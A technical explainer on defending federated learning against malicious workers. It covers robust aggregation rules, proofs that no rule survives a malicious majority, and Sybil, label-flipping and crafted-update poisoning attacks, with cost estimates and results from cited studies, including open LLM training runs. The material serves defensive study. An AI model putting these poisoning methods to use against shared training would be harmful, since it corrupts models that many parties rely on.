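# Malicious majorities in federated learning: what fails, and what can still work

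## Federated training, aggregation rules and malicious workers

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not share. Each party (a phone, a hospital, a bank) computes on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. The server combines these changes and sends back an improved model. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple uses the method for speech recognition in Siri. The method is designed to keep the raw data with the parties that hold it, but without access to that data, the server cannot easily distinguish an honestly computed change from a made-up one.

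Most research on this weakness assumes that attackers are a minority of the participants. Once they make up half or more, no method that uses only the submitted changes can guarantee a good model against every attack. A defence then needs something else, such as clean data on the server or the ability to redo some of the work.

A *worker* is a device or organisation that computes on its own data, and an *update* is what it sends to the server. Of the $n$ workers, $f$ are malicious, so the honest fraction is $\alpha = (n-f)/n$. A malicious majority means $f > n/2$.

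### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model's parameters, a long vector $x_t$, and sends it to the workers. Worker $i$ then computes an update $u_i$. In the simplest version this is a gradient: the direction in which the model's error on a small batch of the worker's data rises fastest. In the common variant known as federated averaging, the worker takes several training steps locally and sends the difference between the old parameters and the new ones. The server feeds all the updates into an *aggregation rule* $F$ and takes a step of size $\gamma$ against the result:

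$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\, F(u_1,\dots,u_n).$$

Then the next round begins.

The usual choice for $F$ is the average, and a single malicious worker can control an average completely. Suppose worker $n$ wants the server to end up with some vector $U$. It sends $u_n = nU - \sum_{i<n} u_i$, and then

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i<n} u_i + nU - \sum_{i<n} u_i\Big) = U.$$

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that if the server combines the workers' updates in a weighted sum with no zero weights, a single malicious worker can set the result to any vector. Reweighting the workers therefore doesn't help unless the server already knows whose weight to set to zero.

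### Four rules for a malicious minority

The standard remedy is to replace the average with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far. Statisticians measure this resistance by the *breakdown point*, the smallest fraction of corrupted values at which an estimator's error can grow without limit. The breakdown point is effectively zero for the average and one half for the best rules.

With the *coordinate-wise median*, the server sets each parameter $j$ to the middle value of what the workers sent for it, $[F]_j = \mathrm{med}_i\,[u_i]_j$. This works for any $f < n/2$.

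The *trimmed mean* also goes parameter by parameter. The server sorts the $n$ values as $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(n)}$, throws away the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$[F]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} v_{(i)}.$$

It needs $n > 2f$, since otherwise nothing remains to average, and it needs a value for $f$, which the server has to guess.

The *geometric median* handles each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $F = \arg\min_z \sum_i \lVert z - u_i\rVert$, and is also designed for $f < n/2$. The distances must not be squared, because the point that minimises the sum of *squared* distances is the ordinary average, which has the weakness above. Blanchard and colleagues showed that restricting the choice to vectors that some worker actually sent does not fix this. If $f-1$ attackers send very distant vectors,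 they shift the average of the whole set, and the last attacker can send exactly that shifted average, which the rule then selects.

Their own rule, *Krum*, avoids this trick by ignoring remote vectors. Each update gets a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j\rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The server adopts the single update with the lowest score. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2 < n$. It also requires that the noise in honest gradients be small relative to the gradient itself, a condition that gets harder to meet as the number of parameters grows. In practice many people use *MultiKrum*, which averages several low-scoring updates.

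A one-parameter example shows the difference. Five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and every attacker sends 50.

| Attackers $f$ | Workers $n$ | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7 | 15.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 22.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 25.5 | 25.6 |
| 6 | 11 | 27.7 | 50.0 |

With two or four attackers the median stays inside the range of the honest values, though it does move. At five against five it falls halfway between the two camps, and with a sixth attacker it is simply whatever the attackers want. (It is then further off than the average.)

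Krum fails earlier, while attackers are still a minority. With two attackers among seven workers, it scores each update against its three nearest neighbours. The best honest scores are 0.06 and an attacker's is about 4,773, so the server adopts an honest update. With four attackers among nine, Krum still counts three neighbours, but each attacker now has three accomplices at distance zero. An attacker's score is therefore 0, and the server adopts the attackers' value of 50. The condition $2f+2<n$ excludes this case. Counting one more neighbour also fixes it, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) use that version of the rule in *Byzantine Machine Learning* to prove a bound for Krum and MultiKrum whenever $n > 2f$.

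These rules can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, spread unevenly over 1,000 workers. The average and the trimmed mean both gave 86.6% accuracy, MultiKrum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum, which keeps only one update per round, gave 46.9%.

### What attackers may do, and what "tolerate" means

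The usual threat model assumes powerful attackers. Malicious workers can send any vector they like, know the aggregation rule, collude, and see the honest updates before choosing their own. They are called *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave arbitrarily. They cannot alter another worker's message or tamper with the server, which follows its instructions. A worker gains nothing by staying silent, because in the model of Blanchard and colleagues the server records a zero vector for it and continues.

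Real attackers usually know less. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), for example, assumes attackers who see only the combined result of each round and never an individual honest update. Theorists prefer to assume the stronger attacker because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against the weaker one. These rules also require the server to see each update separately, so they do not combine directly with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual updates from the server to protect privacy.

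To *tolerate* $f$ attackers means that the error stays bounded whatever they send. Bareilles and colleagues put a number on this. Let $S$ be the set of honest workers and $\bar u_S$ the average of their updates. The robustness coefficient of a rule is

$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert u_i - \bar u_S\rVert^2},$$

where the supremum runs over all possible updates and all possible choices of which $n-f$ workers are honest. The numerator is how far the server's result lies from the honest average, and the denominator is how much honest workers disagree among themselves. If $\kappa^*$ is finite, training gets to a minimum of the honest workers' own loss, up to an error that grows in proportion to $\kappa^*$.

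A rule can have a finite $\kappa^*$ only if $n > 2f$, and even then $\kappa^*$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 workers, this lower bound is 0.125 for ten attackers, 2 for forty and 24.5 for forty-nine, so the guarantee weakens well before it disappears at fifty. A malicious minority also slows training. For convex problems, where any local minimum is a global one, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018) showed in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* that reaching a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible takes extra rounds in proportion to $(f/n)^2/\varepsilon^2$, and that no algorithm can avoid this term.

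A bounded error is a much stronger property than having survived known attacks, because an attacker who knows the rule can tailor the attack to it. But $\kappa^*$ measures error relative to the disagreement among honest workers, so when their data differ a lot, a bounded error can still ruin the model. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, attacked the coordinate-wise median on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 workers holding uneven shares of the data. In each round, their attack searched for the largest distortion that would get past the median. With 10% of the workers malicious, the model's best accuracy over the whole run was 33.1%. With 20% malicious, still far below one half, it was 10.6%, about what guessing gives with ten classes.

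### How attackers come to outnumber honest workers

The easiest way to gain a majority is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party registers many false identities so that any rule that counts workers counts that party many times. Fung and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Ten honest workers each held the images of a different digit, and the server averaged their updates. The attacker's identities held images of the digit 1 labeled as 7. With one such identity, the final model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it read 96.2% of them as 7s, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. The attacker controlled just two of the twelve workers, but only one honest worker held any 1s, so the attacker had a two-to-one majority on that digit.

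Weighting workers by dataset size doesn't help, since workers report the size themselves and can inflate it. Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, a defence in which the server gives less weight to workers whose updates over time point in unusually similar directions. It doesn't assume a limit on the number of attackers, but it relies on their updates being similar. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested FoolsGold on simulated hospitals predicting deaths from real patient records. It stopped Sybils that sent similar updates but failed when the Sybils perturbed their updates individually.

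The same experiments tested the standard rules against a rising share of Sybils. Three robust rules held while the Sybils were a minority, but all of them failed when half of the participants were Sybils that had trained on real records with the labels flipped. An identity check held with up to 60% Sybils. In this scheme, a licensing authority issues credentials to hospitals, and the server combines updates only from senders that have one. The check should also work above 60%, because a registry can turn away everyone without a credential at any share of Sybils. The protection depends on the authority's honesty and doesn't cover a licensed hospital that poisons its own updates, which the check let through. Where no such authority exists, a probation period can at least require substantial computation for each identity. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021), a newcomer must compute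 a run of gradients that randomly chosen peers approve before its work counts.

Instead of inventing workers, an attacker can take over real ones with malware or by renting a botnet, but this costs far more. Mozaffari and colleagues assume that a hijacked device costs \$1 and that one device in a hundred runs the application under attack. A hundred malicious workers with real data then cost \$10,000, because the attacker has to buy 10,000 devices to find them, while a hundred fake workers cost \$100. In a hybrid attack, the attacker hijacks a handful of real workers, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the fake workers synthetic images. At a 20% malicious share, a \$500 attack with five real workers and 244 fakes reduced accuracy under median aggregation to 11.5%, nearly as low as the \$20,000 attack that used only real workers.

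These prices are assumptions, and the experiments test no more than 30% malicious workers. At the same prices, adding enough fake workers to outnumber 1,000 honest ones would cost about \$1,000, and hijacking half of the 1,000 would cost about \$50,000.

### How large a share is realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that a malicious majority is not a realistic possibility in large commercial systems, and that even the malicious minorities assumed in most research papers are unrealistic. Published attacks assume that up to 25% of workers are malicious, and defences up to 50%. Gboard has around a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25%. They estimate that, realistically, at most 0.1% of workers would be malicious if attackers can only corrupt the data on a device, and at most 0.01% if attackers must break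 into the device and write its updates directly.

Their reasons are mostly economic. An attacker needs hardware (about \$25 a phone) or a botnet, has to evade malware scanners and Android's own integrity checks, and must keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone who can do this could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit share of workers, but would probably also control the server, in which case no aggregation rule would help. *RoFL* (2021) adds that an attacker is unlikely to hold a large share round after round, because the server picks each round's workers at random from a much larger pool.

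Even the plain average held up fairly well at these low shares. With 0.01% of workers sending crafted updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.4% to 73.4% on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset. This doesn't quite contradict the claim that one malicious worker can stop an average from converging, although Shejwalkar and colleagues think it does. The algebra behind that claim holds in any round that includes an attacker, but when 0.01% of workers are malicious, a random sample of 50 includes one only about once in 200 rounds, and training recovers in between.

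The 0.1% and 0.01% figures come from surveys and conversations with practitioners, not from measurements of actual attacks. They also rest on the stated assumption that the operator already keeps Sybils out. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that if someone can run millions of fake accounts, the operator should fix that before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means that their estimate mostly doesn't contradict the Sybil literature. Mozaffari and colleagues make the same distinction, putting the malicious share at under 1% where attackers must compromise real devices in a well-defended system and over 10% where they can inject fake ones. Whether a malicious majority is plausible depends on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain each identity and how many honest participants there are to outnumber.

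Both numbers can be small in the open training runs of the past two years, in which strangers contribute computing power over the internet to train a language model. The training text is public, unlike in ordinary federated learning, but the problem of counting identities is the same. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports an early run, which combined the updates of the 15 best-scoring participants in each round. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. A gatekeeper verified each newcomer's software.

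*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, without a list of approved participants. At least 70 distinct participants contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 submitted updates at each step, and a validator that scores submissions admitted 16.9 of them, from a maximum of 20. Eleven identities would have made up a majority of a full round, compared with some 500 million phones for Gboard, but each identity would also have had to pass the validator's scoring. The gap between 24.4 and 16.9 does not show how many participants were hostile, because the operators deliberately kept more participants active than there were places, and the rejected submissions include failed checks and poor-quality work as well as suspected cheating.

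## Why updates alone cannot identify the honest side once attackers reach half

Suppose ten workers each send the server one number. Workers 1 to 5 send values near −1, and workers 6 to 10 send values near +1. The server knows that five are malicious, but not which five. The values fit two explanations. In world A, workers 1 to 5 are honest, the right update is about −1, and the other five made up their values. In world B, workers 6 to 10 are honest and the right update is about +1.

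The server receives the same ten numbers in both worlds, so any fixed rule gives the same output $z$ in both. The distances from $z$ to −1 and to +1 add up to at least 2, so $z$ is wrong by at least 1 in one of the worlds. An answer of −1 is exactly right in world A but wrong by 2 in world B. An answer of 0 is wrong by 1 in both, and no answer has a smaller worst-case error.

The attackers also choose how far apart the two camps are. If the gap is $D$ instead of 2, the server's error is at least $D/2$ in one of the two worlds. Because nothing limits $D$, the error is unbounded, even though the honest workers agree almost perfectly in both worlds.

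The same argument holds when attackers are the majority. If seven of the ten workers are malicious, two of them can imitate the three honest workers by sending updates near −1 while the other five send updates near +1. The server again receives five updates near each value, and the three honest workers could be in either group.

This argument fails when fewer than half the workers are malicious. If at most four of ten workers are malicious, at least six are honest, and any two groups of six share at least two members. Those two workers are honest whichever group is the honest one, so their updates limit how far apart the two possible right answers can be. In general, with $n$ workers and $f$ attackers, two candidate groups of $n-f$ honest workers share at least $n-2f$ members. This guaranteed overlap falls to zero at $f = n/2$.

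### The formal proof

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, turned this argument into a theorem about learning from data. Here each worker $i$ has a preferred model $\theta_i$. An honest worker supplies data labeled according to $\theta_i$, perhaps with some noise, while a malicious worker can supply any dataset. Workers may also keep personal models, but the theorem concerns the shared model $\rho$ that the server computes.

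They first define what it would mean to tolerate $f$ malicious workers out of $n$. There must be a constant $C$ such that the following holds for every possible set $H$ of $n-f$ honest workers, all preferred models and all $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$. Once the honest workers supply enough data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the malicious workers submit,

$$\lVert \rho - \bar\theta_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; C^2 \max_{h,h' \in H} \lVert \theta_h - \theta_{h'} \rVert^2 + \varepsilon .$$

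Here $\bar\theta_H$ is the average of the honest workers' preferred models. The definition is lenient because the shared model may be further from this average when the honest workers disagree more, and $C$ can be as large as one likes. Even so, no algorithm satisfies it when $f \ge n/2$. The proof needs only models with a single parameter.

1. Let $m$ be $n/2$, rounded down. Workers 1 to $m$ have the preferred model −1 and workers $m+1$ to $2m$ have +1. If $n$ is odd, the one remaining worker has 0. Every worker, malicious or not, submits data that follow faithfully from its preferred model.
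2. Because $f \ge n/2$, there are at most $m$ honest workers. They could all be in the first camp, or all in the second.
3. In either case the honest workers agree exactly, so the maximum on the right-hand side is zero and $C$ drops out. What remains is the requirement that the squared error be at most $\varepsilon$.
4. Take $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $\delta = 1/3$. If the honest workers are in the first camp, $\rho$ must lie within 1/2 of −1 with probability at least 2/3. If they are in the second, $\rho$ must lie within 1/2 of +1 with probability at least 2/3.
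5. The submitted data are the same in both cases, so both requirements apply to the same $\rho$. Each fails with probability at most 1/3, so both hold together with probability at least 1/3. But then −1 and +1 would be at most $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$ apart, and they are 2 apart.

More data doesn't help, because the requirement already allows for as much honest data as needed. The attackers in this proof also follow the protocol, so nothing they do looks like an attack. The only thing wrong with their data is that it came from the wrong model.

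The same construction gives the minimum error when attackers are a minority. Farhadkhani and colleagues put $n-f$ workers at 0 and $f$ workers at 1. The workers at 0 could be the whole honest group, and since they agree exactly, the server must answer 0. But the honest group could also consist of the $f$ workers at 1 and $n-2f$ of those at 0. Its average would then be $f/(n-f)$, so the answer 0 would be wrong by that amount, and $C$ can never be smaller.

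This example also explains the bound on the robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$, which compares the server's squared error with the honest workers' own spread. The squared error is $p^2$ and the variance among the honest workers is $p(1-p)$, so the ratio is

$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

With four attackers among ten workers, $p$ is 2/3 and the ratio is 2. With five, $p$ is 1, so the honest workers have no spread. The server's answer is still wrong, so the ratio is infinite.

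### One half in statistics and in optimisation

Statisticians found the same limit for estimates of a central value. The median has a breakdown point of one half, and no estimator that shifts by $D$ whenever every data point shifts by $D$ can do better. The shift condition is needed because a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same value would never break down.

The proof again corrupts two different samples into the same dataset. The first sample has ten values near 0, and the second has the same ten values shifted up by $D$. Moving the last five values of the first sample up by $D$ and the first five values of the second down by $D$ makes the samples identical. If corrupting half a sample could move the estimate by at most $r$, the estimates for the original samples would be at most $2r$ apart. But they are $D$ apart, and $D$ can be larger than $2r$.

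The federated version does not need the condition about shifts because it measures how far an estimate is from the right answer, not how far the estimate moves. A server that always returns 7 therefore fails even without that condition.

Gupta and Vaidya's work on distributed optimisation leads to the same limit. In that setting, each worker has its own loss function, and the aim is to minimise the honest workers' average loss. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that no algorithm can guarantee anything meaningful when half or more of the workers are malicious. To adapt the ten-worker example, let workers 1 to 5 have the loss $\frac12(x+1)^2$ and workers 6 to 10 the loss $\frac12(x-1)^2$. Whatever $x$ the server picks, the honest workers' average loss is at least 1/2 above its minimum in one of the two worlds.

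Current work treats the limit as settled. For example, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) presents a faster training method for workers that send compressed updates. It assumes $f < n/2$ because no error target is achievable in general otherwise.

### How the standard rules fail

A rule with no guarantee could still give tolerable answers in practice. To see how the usual rules perform against a coordinated majority, suppose four honest workers send −1.2, −1.1, −0.9 and −0.8, which average −1, and six attackers send 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10.

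| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Median | 0.925 | 1.925 |
| Trimmed mean, four cut from each end | 0.925 | 1.925 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The median is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth values in order, and both come from attackers. Whenever attackers hold a strict majority, the median lies between their smallest and largest values, because there are too few honest values to reach the middle, even if they are all at one end. The attackers can make that range as narrow as they like and put it anywhere. With many parameters, the same applies to each parameter separately.

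Trimming can't remove six attackers from ten workers, because the server can't identify which end they are at and would have to cut six values from both. It can cut at most four from each end, which in the example removes all four honest workers and leaves two attackers.

Krum adopts the update with the closest neighbours, so the lowest score wins. If the server correctly assumes that six of the ten workers are attackers, it scores each update against $10-6-2 = 2$ neighbours. The lowest honest score is 0.05, but an attacker wins with 0.0025 because attackers can agree on nearly identical values while honest workers differ by chance. Assuming fewer attackers makes things worse. Krum's original condition allows at most three attackers among ten workers, and under that assumption it counts five neighbours. Each honest worker has only three honest neighbours, so its score must include at least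 two attackers. The lowest honest score therefore rises to about 6.2, while the lowest attacker score is only 0.025. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, most of which come from attackers.

The geometric median fails just as completely. Suppose $f$ of the $n$ updates are copies of one vector $v$, where $f$ is more than half of $n$. If the server moves its answer a distance $s$ away from $v$, the total distance to the copies grows by $fs$, and the total distance to the other updates shrinks by at most $(n-f)s$. Since $f$ is larger than $n-f$, the overall total grows, so the geometric median is $v$.

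In this example the plain average comes closest to the honest value, even though a single attacker can control it. This is partly because the attackers here did not try to exploit the average. It is also because robust rules give less weight to updates that disagree with the majority, so when the majority is malicious, they give less weight to the honest updates.

### Random choices and longer records

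A server might try to escape by randomising. If its answer $Z$ is random, the server draws it from the same distribution in world A and world B, because it has received the same messages. An answer can't be less than 1 away from both −1 and +1, so the probabilities of being that close to each add up to at most 1. In one of the worlds, then, the server gets within 1 of the right answer at most half of the time. Tossing a coin between the two camps achieves this. Measured by average squared error, randomising doesn't help at all. Averaged over the two worlds, that error is

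$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Z+1)^2 + (Z-1)^2\big] = 1 + \mathbb{E}[Z^2],$$

which is smallest when the server always answers 0.

The server's chance of identifying the honest workers falls as their share shrinks. If only two of ten workers are honest, the eight attackers can split into four pairs, each sending its own consistent set of updates. Any of the five pairs could then be the honest one, and in the worst case a random pick is right one time in five.

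Watching the workers over thousands of rounds does not help the server identify the honest side if each attacker picks a false dataset at the start and, in every round, sends exactly the update that an honest worker with that dataset would send. Suppose workers 6 to 10 are the attackers in world A, and workers 1 to 5 are the attackers in world B. Each worker uses the same dataset in both worlds, but the datasets that are real in world A are false in world B, and vice versa. Training starts from the same model $x_0$ in both worlds. If the model $x_t$ is the same in both, every worker sends the same update in both, so the server computes the same $x_{t+1}$. By induction, the whole record of training is identical. A reputation score or consistency test is computed from that record, so it gives the same result in both worlds. When workers draw random batches of data, the two records have the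 same probability distribution, and the argument about random answers applies.

An attacker can therefore do a lot of harm without ever sending a strange update. The main theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns a single attacker that can send any gradients it likes. If those gradients converge over time and drive the shared model to some target, the attacker could instead bring the model as close to that target as desired by honestly processing a suitable false dataset. The proof requires convex losses, a constant step size, and a learning method that recovers any worker's preferred model once that worker supplies enough data. Linear and logistic regression meet the last condition. Deep neural networks generally don't, though the theory essentially covers an attacker that targets only the final layer of a network whose other layers stay fixed.

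They also tried it on handwritten digits. A single attacker faced ten honest workers with 6,000 images each and wanted a model that reads every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. About 2,000 fabricated images were enough to steer the shared model, against 60,000 honest ones. The attacker was far from a majority and succeeded only because the method combined the workers' contributions much as an average does. When they limited how strongly any one worker could influence the shared model, as the geometric median does, inventing gradients no longer gave the attacker control. The experiment is therefore evidence that the disguise works, but it doesn't show what a majority can do.

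Such an attacker could hand over its entire dataset and prove that it did every calculation correctly. Farhadkhani and colleagues add that, where no ground truth exists, the attacker can insist that its data are sincere. In content moderation, for instance, people disagree about which words are abusive, and a server that discards unusual data may discard a minority's views.

Longer records of workers' updates help against random noise. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, compared workers that send their latest gradient with workers that send a running average of recent gradients, a technique called local momentum. They proved that momentum removes the part of the final error caused by random batches, but not the part caused by differences between the honest workers' data. Consistent with this, in their experiments with 17 workers, four of them malicious, momentum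 improved results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 under all three attacks tested, but the results were still worse than those from averaging only the honest workers. If more rounds can't remove the effect of honest differences in data, they also can't expose an attacker who imitates such a difference.

### Differences in honest data lower the limit

When fewer than half the workers are malicious, the $n-2f$ workers who belong to both candidate honest groups provide protection, but only if they have relevant data. Suppose three of ten workers are malicious, and consider a parameter on which workers 4 to 7 have no data, so their loss does not depend on it. Workers 1 to 3 have the loss $\frac12(x-z)^2$ and workers 8 to 10 have $\frac12 x^2$. The right answer is $z$ if workers 1 to 7 are the honest ones, and 0 if workers 4 to 10 are. The server receives the same updates in both cases and $z$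 can be any number, so 30% attackers are enough to make the error unbounded.

This is also why two false identities were enough in the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues, where only one honest worker had data on the targeted digit.

Allouah and colleagues worked out how far the limit falls. They measure the differences between honest workers with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $S$ be the set of honest workers, $L_i$ the loss of worker $i$ and $L_S$ the average loss over $S$. The condition is that for every model $x$,

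$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert \nabla L_i(x) - \nabla L_S(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_S(x)\rVert^2 .$$

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. $G$ bounds the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest group, where the average gradient is zero. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow with the average gradient, which is usually larger further from that model.

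Earlier theory mostly set $B$ to zero, but that excludes even simple regression problems. In one of their examples, two honest workers fit a straight line through the origin with slope $\theta$. The first has the single data point $(1, 0)$ and the second has $(0, 1)$. The first worker's gradient is $\theta$, and the second's is always zero because the slope doesn't affect the prediction at an input of 0. The variance of the two gradients is $\theta^2/4$, which no constant $G^2$ can bound for every $\theta$. But this variance equals the square of the average gradient, so the condition holds with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

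Their theorem covers losses that are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a curvature of at least some $\mu > 0$, and smooth, meaning that the curvature also has an upper limit. For such losses, with $G > 0$, an algorithm can guarantee a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the honest minimum only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

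When $B = 0$, the limit is the familiar one half. It falls to a third when $B^2 = 1$, a quarter when $B^2 = 2$, and a tenth when $B^2 = 8$, so in that last case one attacker among ten workers reaches the limit.

The example with uninformative workers shows where the formula comes from. In either candidate group, $f$ workers have the same gradient $g$ and $n-2f$ have gradient zero. With $p = f/(n-f)$ as before, the average gradient is $pg$ and the variance is $p(1-p)\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is $(1-p)/p = (n-2f)/f$ times the squared norm of the average. The example satisfies the condition whenever $B^2$ is at least $(n-2f)/f$, which is the same as $f/n \ge 1/(2+B^2)$. With three attackers among ten workers, $(n-2f)/f$ is 4/3, and $1/(2+4/3)$ is 0.3. The full proof gives the shared workers' losses a very slight curvature instead of none, which also yields the minimum error below the limit.

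Allouah and colleagues also proved that ordinary gradient descent with a robust rule works whenever the rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa$ satisfies $\kappa B^2 < 1$. For a rule with the best conceivable coefficient, $f/(n-2f)$, this condition is equivalent to $f/n < 1/(2+B^2)$, so the theoretical limit can't be lowered. However, they knew of no rule that attains this coefficient, and the guarantees for known rules hold only for smaller values of $f/n$.

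In their experiments on handwritten digits, ten honest workers each held images of a single digit while the number of attackers rose from one to nine. They combined Krum, the two kinds of median and the trimmed mean with a step that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours. Training failed with all four rules once attackers made up more than a quarter of all workers, which happened at four attackers. The attackers used a crude method, flipping the sign of their gradients. These failures don't prove that every rule would fail at that point, but they fit a limit well below one half.

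In a regression problem, by contrast, a robust rule coped with three attackers and seven honest workers that each held one data point. A large difference between datasets doesn't by itself make training fail with 30% attackers, because $1/(2+B^2)$ is the limit for the hardest problem with a given $B$. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a value that always satisfies the condition, $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest worker's loss and $\mu$ is now the corresponding lower constant for the average loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, $B^2$ is 19 and the limit is just under 5%. But a smaller $B$ may also fit the same data, so a real system with that ratio may tolerate more attackers.

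Ruan and colleagues sharpened the error bound in 2026 but left the limit where it was. For a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, they showed that the unavoidable error from differing data is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}.$$

For the best conceivable coefficient, this expression agrees with the earlier bound. For other rules it is larger, sometimes much larger. With 100 workers, 20 attackers and $B^2 = 2$, the best conceivable $\kappa$ is 1/3, and the expression equals $G^2$. At $\kappa = 0.45$ it is $4.5\,G^2$, and it grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches 0.5, even though 20% attackers is below the theoretical limit of 25%. The proof constructs an artificial rule with the given $\kappa$ whose errors are in the most harmful direction. So $\kappa$ alone doesn't guarantee a smaller error, but a particular rule such as the median may do better.

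### What the proof assumes

Once attackers make up half of the participants, no aggregation rule can identify the honest side from updates alone, whatever the model or amount of data, but this result relies on five assumptions.

- The server has no reason to trust one worker more than another. If it knew that workers 1 to 5 were hospitals it had worked with for years, world A would be more likely than world B, and it could act on that.
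- The server knows nothing about the right update except what the workers send. Even a rough estimate of its own, from a few clean examples, could tell −1 from +1. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods of this kind from their analysis, on the grounds that servers often have no such data.
- The server must return a single answer. The pair −1 and +1 contains a good answer in both worlds.
- The attackers keep their share in every round. The induction over rounds needs two camps that are equally believable throughout. If honest workers hold a clear majority in some rounds, the argument doesn't apply to those rounds.
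- The attackers may do anything, and it costs them nothing. Nobody checks their work against data they were supposed to use, and nobody pays or fines them according to the result. Checking only that an update follows from the worker's own data would not be enough, since the attackers in the proof calculate correctly.

The last assumption also makes this a result about the worst possible attack, so a majority that attacks badly can still lose. Suppose the four honest workers send the same values as before, −1.2, −1.1, −0.9 and −0.8, but the six attackers don't coordinate and send −40, −15, −7, 9, 20 and 50. The median is now −1.0, exactly the honest average. Krum, scoring against two neighbours, picks −1.1 or −0.9, because each attacker's value is far from all the others. A defence can therefore survive 60% attackers in an experiment without contradicting the proof. But unless the defence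 relaxes one of the five assumptions, a better attack by the same workers would have defeated it.

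## What a server's prior beliefs about its workers can change

The impossibility proof assumes that the server has no reason to trust one worker more than another. If the server does have a reason, such as a signed contract or a passed inspection, it can express this as a *prior belief* $p_i$, the probability it assigns to worker $i$ being honest before it sees any of that worker's updates.

### The odds that one group is honest

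Suppose the workers fall into two groups, A and B, whose updates are incompatible, so at most one group can be honest. The odds that A is honest and B malicious, rather than the reverse, are

$$\frac{\Pr(A \text{ honest},\, B \text{ malicious})}{\Pr(B \text{ honest},\, A \text{ malicious})} = \prod_{i\in A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i\in B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

This is a textbook use of Bayes' rule, and the numbers that follow are invented. It is not a published guarantee for federated learning. It assumes that each worker is honest or malicious independently of the others, and that the updates are equally plausible whether a worker is honest or malicious. The server therefore learns nothing from the updates' content and has only its priors to use.

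If the server has the same belief $p$ about everyone, the odds reduce to

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{|A|-|B|}.$$

When three workers disagree with seven, the odds on which group is honest depend on $p$, the server's prior probability that any one worker is honest. At $p = 0.7$, the odds are 30 to 1 for the seven. At $p = 0.5$ they are even, and at $p = 0.3$ they are 30 to 1 for the three. This makes some sense, since a server that expects most workers to be malicious should expect the honest ones to form the smaller group.

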